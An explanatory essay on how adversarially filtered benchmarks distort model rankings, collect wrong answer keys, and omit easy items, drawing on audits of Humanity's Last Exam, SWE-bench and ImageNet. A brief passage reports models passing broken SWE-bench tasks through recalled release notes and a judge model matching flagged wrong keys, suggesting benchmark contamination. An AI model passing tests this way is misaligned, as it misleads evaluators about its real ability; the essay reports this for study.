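Bowman and Dahl give a more realistic example, in which developers deliberately train a new model without any of the data that the adversary learned from. That model would be less likely to repeat the adversary's mistakes, even if it understood language no better. They worry that this practice could slow progress and lead to false claims of discovery.

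Someone could exploit the same kind of weakness to make a particular model look bad. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU questions without changing their meaning, looking for versions that lowered one model's score while barely affecting others. They found enough to change the models' ranking. They altered questions instead of filtering them, but in both cases the ranking depends on the test maker's knowledge of one model's weak points.

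By 2022 Bowman had concluded that building a benchmark entirely from a system's failures is "unfixably broken". He calls the predictable errors in how it orders models "ranking artifacts". He still recommends the method for collecting training data and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. For benchmarks, he would rather have careful workers write a smaller, representative set of items and check them thoroughly.

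Bowman also co-authored the 18-model study, which reaches a milder conclusion. In it, Phang and colleagues say that adversarial test sets can be a viable way to make harder benchmarks if researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't use the adversaries to measure how difficult the items are. Whether "unfixably" is too strong depends on how well the proposed fixes work.

### Using several adversaries

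One fix is to select items using the failures of several models, so that the whole penalty doesn't fall on one model. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the failures. Here are the scores of A, B and C under five rules.

| Items the builder keeps | Number kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Those that C fails | 300 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
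| Those that at least one model fails | 510 | 61% | 61% | 41% |
| Those that at least two models fail | 160 | 19% | 19% | 44% |
| Those that all three models fail | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping every item that at least one model fails is fair to all three models, because removing the items they all passed takes the same number of correct answers from each. Artificial Analysis used this kind of rule for CritPt v2, dropping the physics questions that seven leading models had always solved.

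Requiring at least two models to fail an item puts the weakest model first again. A and B share many errors, and their joint failures account for 100 of the 160 items. C makes unusual errors that the other models seldom share. A majority rule therefore penalizes models that resemble the rest of the panel. If strong models resemble one another more than weak ones do, the rule tends to penalize the strong ones.

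Builders still use rules like this. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, the researchers generated 2,200 questions and tried them on four models. They then reviewed by hand the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly. Of these, 147 had been answered correctly by no model, 256 by one and 610 by two.

These counts mean that the four models averaged 36% on the selected questions and somewhere between 57% and 71% on all 2,200. A new model that was equally accurate overall, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would also score between 57% and 71% on the selected questions, and would appear much more accurate than they are. In practice it would share some of their errors, so its advantage would be smaller.

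Even the rule that is fair to every model on the panel favors models outside the panel. Suppose model D, which is not on the panel, is 80% accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of A, B and C. On the 510 items that at least one of those three failed, D would score 80%, while A, which is equally accurate overall, would score 61%.

Part of the newest models' improvement over older ones on Humanity's Last Exam may come from how its questions were selected, since the selection used only older models' failures.

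Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had similar scores at launch, but only o1 had been used to screen the questions, so the scores don't reliably show which model was better.

Phang and colleagues expect that a varied group of adversaries would reduce the penalty on any one model. They add that it would cost much more to run, and that the filter would still favor items with disputed labels, because it did so with every adversary they tried.

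### Repeated rounds and competitions

Builders can also write new questions against a new model in each round. This transfers the penalty to the new adversary without removing it.

If a set of questions is written against each model in turn, however, the penalties roughly balance. Averaged over the three sets in AdversarialQA, RoBERTa's F1 score is 44.8, BERT's is 41.8 and BiDAF's is 18.5. RoBERTa's average is higher than BERT's, even though RoBERTa scores lower than BERT on the set written against RoBERTa. This approach works for a study of three models, but the organizers of a public leaderboard can't commission a new set of questions for every model that is added.

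The selection also can't be repeated once the model used for it is withdrawn. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators discarded the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The study could create a matching new version of only the unfiltered part, because OpenAI no longer offered the model used for filtering.

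Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to write valid items that fool each system. Between competitions, developers would use an ordinary benchmark. Each system would face its own attackers, so none would start with a score of zero. A system would also gain nothing by making unusual errors, because the attackers could look for those too.

The AdversarialQA data suggest how such a competition might turn out. By the share of questions that fooled the model, the order was sensible, with BiDAF the easiest to beat and RoBERTa the hardest. But Bartolo and colleagues also recorded how long workers took on each task of up to five questions. The average was 9.2 minutes against BiDAF, 12.0 against BERT and 11.4 against RoBERTa, so by that measure BERT was slightly harder to fool than RoBERTa. The organizers of a competition would have to choose one measure in advance and give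 every system equally skilled attackers.

### Harder images, same order

A harder test doesn't have to change the ranking. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of labeled images, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and didn't use any model's errors to select the images.

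Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder, because ImageNet scores almost matched the originals when they used only the easiest images in their pool.

The order hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test dropped to third and the fourth-best rose to first, but they had started only 0.4 points apart. Further down the list of more than 60 models, the paper's examples moved by one place at most. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the better models lost slightly less accuracy.

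ImageNet-A is a useful comparison because its builders did use a model's errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a set of photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares the results of 204 image models on several test sets, including ImageNet-A and Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images.

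On the new images, accuracy followed a nearly perfect straight line. On ImageNet-A, the line bent sharply at 76%, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to how ImageNet-A's builders selected its images.

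ImageNet-A made all the weaker models look equally bad and greatly exaggerated the differences among the stronger ones. It didn't rank the weakest models first, because they failed the same photographs as ResNet-50. A 16-point gain on ImageNet-A could be worth only two points on ordinary photographs, but a developer might mistake it for a breakthrough.

Recht and colleagues' result shows that independently chosen harder items can preserve a ranking, but it doesn't settle the question of bias or noise in the 18-model study. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images fell by only about 11 points and stayed far above chance, while most of the language models lost about half their accuracy on MNLI and ended up close to guessing. The researchers also chose the items differently in the two experiments. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, calls Recht and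 colleagues' finding "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks", and warns that order can still break down when a test is saturated or when developers train models for it.

Difficult items can even improve a ranking. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) describes a program that searches for texts difficult for models. The resulting sets reproduced the models' ranking on the full collection better than random selections did. The formula for item information predicts this if the texts are hard enough to cause errors but not so hard that every model fails.

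### Evidence from current language models

No published study appears to have repeated the 18-model experiment with language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, the judge had to pick the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error.

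Most of the judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error, so Li and colleagues made two harder sets. The first has 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The second has 139 items, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote pairs of answers to make the choice harder, without reference to the judges' mistakes.

When the planted error was a missing qualification, Claude Haiku 4.5 was a better judge than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the items selected by failure, scoring 70.5% to Sonnet's 59.2%. That lead disappeared on the second, independently built set, where Haiku scored 33.3% and Sonnet 36.7%. Li and colleagues made the second set because they were worried about testing judges on items selected because those same judges had got them wrong.

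That worry applies less to this selection rule than to most. Keeping every item that at least one judge failed can't change the order of those seven judges, for the same reason it couldn't change the order of A, B and C. The independent set had only 30 items with a missing qualification, and Sonnet led on those by one item. Haiku's earlier lead could therefore have vanished by chance or because the new items were different. Neither set was selected from the failures of just one judge, so the study doesn't test the effect that Phang and colleagues found.

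A direct test would need no new model runs. Kim, Garg and colleagues also analyzed 349 models' published answers to 12,032 questions. Someone could take each model in turn, keep only the questions it failed, and rank the other 348 on those. Comparing these rankings with the ranking on all 12,032 questions would show how far the order depends on which model's failures the test builder chose. Many of the 349 models are newer than the ones in the 2021 study, although they don't include today's leading systems.

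## Why wrong and disputed answers collect among the hardest items

A model can fail an item because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is wrong. A builder who keeps the items a model fails keeps both kinds of failure. As the filter removes more items with correct keys, items with wrong keys make up a larger share of those that remain.

### Why a better adversary leaves a worse test set

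Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate items have a wrong answer key. The adversary model matches a wrong key only when it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, so assume it fails 95% of these items, or 475. The better the model is at the task, the fewer sound items it fails.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept items with a wrong key |
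|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 90% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
| 98% | 190 | 475 | 71% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{wrong key} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong key}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{wrong key})}{P(\text{kept})}$$

For the second row, this is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1425, or 0.33. A stronger adversary answers more sound items correctly, which shrinks the denominator but hardly changes the numerator. An adversary that never made a mistake would leave only items with wrong keys in the test set.

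ImageNet can be used to check this, because two research groups have had people relabel its 50,000 validation photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the newer relabeling to count wrong labels among the photographs that various classifiers fail. Of all the original labels, 11.1% were wrong, compared with 28% for the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Only 1,892 photographs were misclassified by all 66 classifiers in the main experiment, and 61% of those that the relabeling could settle had a wrong label.

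Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming a different one. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognized, which is what a hard test is supposed to contain.

The 95% in the worked example is too high for these classifiers. A typical one failed only 53% of the mislabeled photographs, perhaps because it had learned from training labels with similar mistakes. With 50% instead of 95%, the shares in the table would fall to 5%, 21% and 57%, but they would still rise as the adversary improves.

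When the adversaries are very accurate, mislabeled items can make up more than half of what a filter leaves. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, but one of Guo's strictest filters left 13 images, seven of which were mislabeled.

People can fix much of this problem by checking the items the filter keeps. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. In a sample of 200 images, Guo's annotator found wrong labels on about 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself, but couldn't decide on 60.

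### What 30% wrong keys do to a ranking

Suppose Good answers 80% of sound items correctly and Great answers 90%. They take a test of 1,000 items, 300 of which have a wrong answer key that neither system ever matches. Good gets 560 marks and Great gets 630, so the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. Even a system that knew every correct answer would score only 70%.

Their order doesn't change, because the 300 bad items treat both systems alike. If we compare the systems item by item, the test is as informative as one with 700 sound items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a general formula for imperfect marking. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the score it receives is

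$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) defines s as the share of right answers that are marked correct and α as the share of wrong answers that are marked correct. If s and α are the same for two systems, the gap between their scores is the gap between their true accuracies multiplied by s − α. In the example, s is 0.7 and α is zero.

The ranking can change when one system matches more of the wrong answer keys than the other. If Good makes the same mistake as the question writer on 75 of the 300 bad items and Great does so on none, Good scores 635 and Great scores 630.

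The cap on scores may have affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, each approved by three experts when OpenAI put the set together. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

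If no system could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published the audit.

When a model passes a broken item, that can be a warning about how the model was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests secretly required. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports a similar anomaly in a model built to score other models' answers. That model agreed with 78% of the answer keys that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that it had trained on benchmark material or that its developers had tuned it too closely to one benchmark.

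Models can pass some broken items. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, but the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions that leading models failed, so it probably also collected questions with wrong answer keys. If only 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong key, and the models were marked wrong on all of those, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed this filter. This estimate is rough because contributors could change a question and try again, and human reviewers then selected from the questions that passed.

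In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used an AI agent and independent experts to compare the answers to 321 text-only questions with the scientific literature. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with published evidence.

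The organisers' figures are lower. Before FutureHouse's report, Phan and colleagues had audited two samples of 300 questions from all subjects and let each question's author answer objections. They removed or revised the types of question that had caused trouble in the first sample, but the second still had a disagreement rate of 15.4%. After the report, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%.

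Much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure comes from how many dissenting experts it takes to fault an answer. If one had been enough, the 18% would have been 25%. Phan and colleagues defend requiring more than one because a single reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience, so a literature search may not find support for a correct answer.

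Physicists at Durham University and elsewhere found more errors while preparing a study of AI reasoning, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). They examined 99 text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. They judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically impossible, which is about 16%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way because the sample is small. They also dropped 11 others as inconsistent, too vague or open to more than one defensible answer. Together, the two groups make up about a quarter of the 99 questions.

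*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covered all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were not accepted unchanged were not necessarily wrong, because the auditors accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and many of their revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scoring. They also marked questions as uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle them or when the field had no clear standard of proof.

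Their results allow a better estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 29.9 points on the text questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and by 7.8 points on all text questions. The changed questions must therefore make up about 26% of the text questions (7.8/29.9), and the same calculation gives the same figure for four other models. Some changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower.

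Every audit found problems with at least 15% of the questions it covered. If 15% to 25% of all the exam's questions are faulty, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 75% to 85%.

Here are the scores that Zhai and colleagues report before and after their corrections:

| Model | All text questions, before | All text questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
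|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. The gap between first and last narrowed slightly, from 20.5 to 19.2 points, whereas fixing the keys in the worked example would widen the gap between the systems. One reason is that the two leading models had matched the original answers to the changed questions much more often than the weakest two had, so the leaders had less to gain from the corrections.

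Grok 4.1 Fast also scored higher on the changed questions, once corrected, than on the others (43% against about 24%). This would be expected if the changed questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were difficult. But the corrections may also have made the questions easier for models, because models suggested some of the changes, although experts made the final decisions.

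On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first, so a test with a larger share of bad items could have ranked these models differently.

### Wrong, underspecified and disputed

The audits found three kinds of bad item, and each needs a different remedy.

A mislabelled item has one right answer, but the key gives another. For one mathematics question in Humanity's Last Exam, the key gave a general formula, and Zhai and colleagues found that the formula failed when they worked out small cases directly. The builder can keep such a question and correct the key.

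An underspecified item leaves out something the answer depends on. One engineering question about the life of a material under repeated stress requires an assumption about the maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is equally standard. A system that uses one million can do every step correctly and still get no credit. The question needs to state the assumption, so changing the key wouldn't fix the item.

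A legitimately disputed item is clear, but informed people disagree about the answer. FutureHouse objected to a question about what adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, eat. The question's author cites papers that record them feeding on nectar, but FutureHouse could find no such record. More evidence might settle that case, while other disputes depend on judgment, such as which of two acceptable replies is more helpful.

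All three kinds tend to survive a filter that keeps the items models fail. Guo also examined VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures, with ten people's answers to each question. The official answer is the most common one, and Guo calls it disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The answer was disputed for 19% of the questions in the sample, but for 66% of those that all six tested models failed. Phang and colleagues similarly found that people agreed less about the MNLI items that survived a strong filter.

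### Scoring against the spread of human answers

There is a case for keeping disputed items and treating the disagreement as information. If 30 of 50 people say that a blurry photograph shows a deer and 20 say a horse, a key that accepts only "deer" throws away the opinion of 40% of them. A fairer test could compare the model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers. One simple measure is the squared distance

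$$D = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave answer k, and $q_k$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Lower is better.

| Model's probabilities | Marked against "deer" | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% deer, 40% horse | Right | 0 |
| 99% deer, 1% horse | Right | 0.30 |
| 40% deer, 60% horse | Wrong | 0.08 |

The third model gets no credit under ordinary marking, but it reflects people's uncertainty much better than the second. Researchers could apply this measure to CIFAR-10, because a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains about 50 people's votes for each test image.

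VQA v2 uses a simpler rule that accepts any answer given by at least three of the ten people. This is fairer to the models, but a filter for the hardest questions still picks out many with disputed answers. When Guo applied the rule, 77% of the questions that all six models failed had a disputed official answer.

This approach suits questions about perception, language or taste, where the test is meant to measure human opinion. It doesn't suit chemistry, because if eight of ten people share a misconception, a system would score best by repeating it in the same proportion. Expert questions also rarely have enough qualified people to show a reliable spread of answers. Land and Bikel take the opposite view of items with no stable best answer, saying that such items can be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items when the scoring treats one answer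 as correct.

### Finding and repairing bad items

The most reliable way to check an item is to have several experts solve it without seeing the answer key, then compare their answers with the key. This is expensive, so auditors usually look for suspicious items first.

Land and Bikel found a way to identify mislabelled items with little effort, using the results of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models are more likely to match the key on a sound item, but often less likely to match it on a mislabelled one, because they give the right answer instead. For each item, the method fits one curve in which the probability of matching the key rises towards 1 as ability increases and another in which it falls towards 0, then checks which fits better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, although this figure relies on the verdicts of another AI model, which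 combined several models' assessments.

The method works only when models of different abilities give different results. If every model fails an item, the results can't distinguish a very hard item from a wrong one. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which all the generative models agreed, though most were items that every model got right. A hard-only test that nearly every model fails is therefore difficult to audit this way.

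People still have to check what the programs flag. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated those tasks and confirmed 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. To repair questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose corrections independently and other experts choose between them.

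Auditors who check only a model's failures can give it an unfair advantage, because they restore marks it should have had without removing marks it didn't earn. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that an earlier model couldn't classify. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Adding the correct labels while still accepting the old ones raised the best model's score by 8 points. Accepting only the correct labels raised it by 1 point, because the model had also received credit for naming objects that weren't there. The top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

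Some items aren't worth repairing. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse published a smaller set of vetted questions instead. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the following month's changes, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026).

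Strict checking can make a test set much smaller without making it easy. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed and kept the 444 that, according to both relabelings, showed only the labeled object. Classifiers not used in the selection averaged 22% on the full set and 44% on the verified one.

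## What a hard-only score leaves out about ordinary performance

A hard-only test set leaves out easier tasks, which may be most of what people ask a system to do. Its score can therefore be a poor guide to everyday performance, even if every answer key is correct.

### Accuracy, one difficulty level at a time

A system's overall accuracy depends on which items it meets. If item i comes up with probability p(i), and the system gets it right with probability r(i), then

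$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_i p(i)\,r(i)$$

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, split this sum by difficulty. Every item belongs to one difficulty level h. The probability of meeting the item is therefore the probability of meeting its level, p(h), times the probability of meeting that particular item within the level, p(i | h). Grouping the items by level gives

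$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_h p(h) \sum_{i \text{ in } h} p(i \mid h)\,r(i) = \sum_h p(h)\,A(h)$$

where A(h) is the system's average accuracy on items at level h. Plotting A(h) against h gives the system's difficulty curve. A builder who adds hard items or deletes easy ones changes p(h), so the overall score can fall by 20 points while the system and its curve stay the same. A hard-only test set gives the top level or two all of the weight and every other level none.

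### Two systems trade places

Suppose 60% of the requests a company receives are easy, 30% are medium and 10% are hard. It is choosing between two systems.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| System A | 99% | 90% | 20% | 88.4% |
| System B | 90% | 80% | 50% | 83.0% |

A's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 99 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 88.4%. In 1,000 ordinary requests, A makes 116 mistakes and B makes 170, but B scores 30 points higher on a test of hard items alone.

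Which system is better depends on the job. A company that answers routine questions would probably prefer A, because B gets 60 easy requests wrong per 1,000 requests, compared with 6 for A. A research group that passes on only its hard problems would prefer B. If easy requests stay twice as common as medium ones, B overtakes A once hard requests exceed about 24% of the total.

With the original mix of requests, B does less damage overall if a mistake on a hard request is more than 2.8 times as damaging as a mistake on any other request.

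A company that could recognize hard requests in advance could send those to B and the rest to A, for an overall accuracy of 91.4%. But a model's own difficulty ratings may not help much with this. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters rated easiest, 59% on the third and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The ratings identified the hardest problems but were of little use in separating the others.

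Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, make the same argument about leaderboards. They illustrate it with a model that solves only easy questions and another that solves fewer questions but some hard ones. They also trained ten language models to judge whether short movie reviews were positive or negative, then tested them on longer reviews. They first defined a review as hard if simple classifiers could seldom predict its label, and eight of the ten models changed rank when harder reviews counted for more. When "hard" meant unlike the training data, nine changed rank.

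In some of the groupings, RoBERTa-large made more mistakes on the easiest reviews than an older, less accurate model did. These results show that the weights given to easy and hard examples matter, but they don't show which weights are right. Someone has to choose them based on the work the system will do.

### Working back to ordinary performance

A test with too many hard items can still yield an estimate of ordinary performance if the tester records accuracy at each difficulty level. Suppose a test is 10% easy, 20% medium and 70% hard, and A scores 41.9% on it while B scores 60%. Multiplying each system's accuracy at each level by the ordinary shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, then adding the results, again gives 88.4% for A and 83.0% for B. This is the same as giving each easy item a weight of 6, each medium item 1.5 and each hard item 1/7.

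To do this, the tester has to know how common each level is in ordinary use, and the test must include some easy items. In the example, medium and hard requests contribute 29 points to each system's overall accuracy (27 + 2 for A and 24 + 5 for B). With no easy items in the test, either system's true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 89%. The tester could not tell which system was ahead, because A's whole lead comes from the easy requests.

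A few easy items aren't enough either. With only ten, the estimate of B's overall accuracy would have a standard error of nearly six points.

The items at each level must also be a fair sample of items of that difficulty. Suppose half the hard requests involve reading tables, which A always gets wrong, and half involve long contracts, on which it scores 40%. If the builder includes only the tables, A's measured accuracy at the hard level is zero instead of 20%, and its estimated overall accuracy falls to 86.4%. That error is small because hard requests are rare. But if the builder selects only items that A failed at every level, A's measured accuracy is zero throughout, and reweighting the levels cannot correct the estimate.

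If easy items are deleted at random, a tester can restore their original weight by giving more weight to those that remain. SMART filtering, for example, keeps a random tenth of the easy items, so a tester could count each of those ten times. This correction isn't possible for Humanity's Last Exam, because its model filter left so few easy questions and there is no ordinary mix of expert questions to weight the rest by.

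### Digits, clothes and small photographs

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried the method on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error rate of a range of earlier models on it, and divided the scale into five levels.

From each collection they built three hard-weighted sets. The first was half ordinary images and half the hardest images available. The second was the same, but its hard images came in equal numbers from every class, such as coats or sandals. For the third, they removed every image at the easiest level and added the hardest ones.

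They trained two kinds of classifier on each set, a simple neural network and a convolutional network (a type better suited to images), and repeated each experiment 20 times. They then used each classifier's difficulty curve to estimate its accuracy on ordinary images, and compared the estimate with its actual accuracy. These are the results for the simple network on Fashion-MNIST:

| Hard-weighted set | Score on that set | Estimate for ordinary images | Actual accuracy on ordinary images |
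|---|---|---|---|
| Half ordinary, half hardest | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| The same, with hard images balanced by class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| Easiest removed, hardest added | 53.5% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

Across all three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were within one percentage point of the actual figure. Both exceptions came from sets balanced by class. If most of the hard images in a collection are coats, a set with equal numbers of coats and sandals is not a fair sample of hard images. The worse estimate, in the second row of the table, was 3.8 points too high, but still much closer than the raw score, which was almost ten points too low.

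The good estimates for the third kind of set are less convincing than they look. That kind of set had no images at the easiest level, so the formula alone can't give a classifier's performance on such images, and the estimates must rest on some assumption about that level.

The classifiers were also small, and the researchers chose most of the hard images in a way designed to meet the condition. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues point out that people who build test sets in practice often construct or select hard items in ways that violate it, and that no one can then recover ordinary performance without knowing exactly how the selection changed the items.

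It is also hard to decide which items count as easy, since a scale based on models' errors can go out of date as models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried to estimate the difficulty of math and coding problems from the internal activity of 60 models. They could recover human difficulty ratings much more reliably than ratings based on models' results. As they trained one small model to be better at math, the signal for the human ratings grew stronger and the signal for the model-based ratings grew weaker.

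Another option is to grade items by what they require, so their levels don't change when a better model appears. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) plots the accuracy of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, on 16,108 items against how much knowledge of natural science each item requires, on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Skills that drop out of the test

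Filtering out the items a model gets right can remove a whole skill from a test if the model has mastered that skill. Bowman and Dahl argue that filtered tests tend to concentrate on a few kinds of failure instead of covering the whole task.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 items depend on understanding the word "not". The adversary model fails 200 of the other items, which become the test set, and gets everything else right. Two new models each answer 100 of those 200 correctly, so both score 50% on the filtered test. Both also get the 650 remaining items without "not" right. If one model gets all the "not" items right and the other gets them all wrong, their accuracy on the original 1,000 items is 90% and 75%.

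A newer model can fail questions that its predecessor answered correctly, even when it is more accurate overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found this for all five small open models whose older and newer versions they compared. The newer versions were 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. In one example, a question asked for the loudest animal on Earth. An older version of Alibaba's Qwen chose the blue whale, the answer in the key, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

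The older versions solved between 43 and 125 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Each newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. A test set made only of the older version's failures would contain none of these problems.

The lost HumanEval problems also weren't simply the ones that the older version had barely solved. Sheng and Lu compared the older version's confidence on items that its successor lost (got wrong after the older version had got them right) and items that it kept. On a hard multiple-choice test, the older version was less confident on a randomly chosen lost item than on a randomly chosen kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% would be chance. The HumanEval figures are rough because few problems were lost and each model answered only once.

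Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for losses on a larger scale. They compared models before and after further training, in nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, on 12 benchmarks. They counted the items that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from guessing. (Two programs that flip a coin on true/false questions would appear to "forget" 25% of them.)

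The losses were mostly small to moderate, with larger ones in culture and general knowledge, while many models improved substantially in math and logic. Some of the losses were failures to give a usable answer. For example, a model specialized in programming might answer a question about US presidents and then add computer code. The losses were usually smaller than in the example with "not", but they still matter to someone who relies on the lost skill, even if the model has improved at algebra.

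The image classifiers in Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' experiments lost more accuracy. Those trained without the easiest images did worse on such images in almost every case. On CIFAR-10, the simple network trained this way scored 24.5% on ordinary images, compared with 43.2% when it had trained on ordinary images. Its hard-weighted test set contained none of the easiest images, so it could not have shown how much of that loss was on them.

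### Do current models still fail easy items?

A hard-only score leaves out mistakes on easy items, which would matter little if the best models never made any. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 earlier models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They set difficulty by how often people would be expected to fail. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but almost none of the models was fully reliable even at the lowest difficulty levels. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items.

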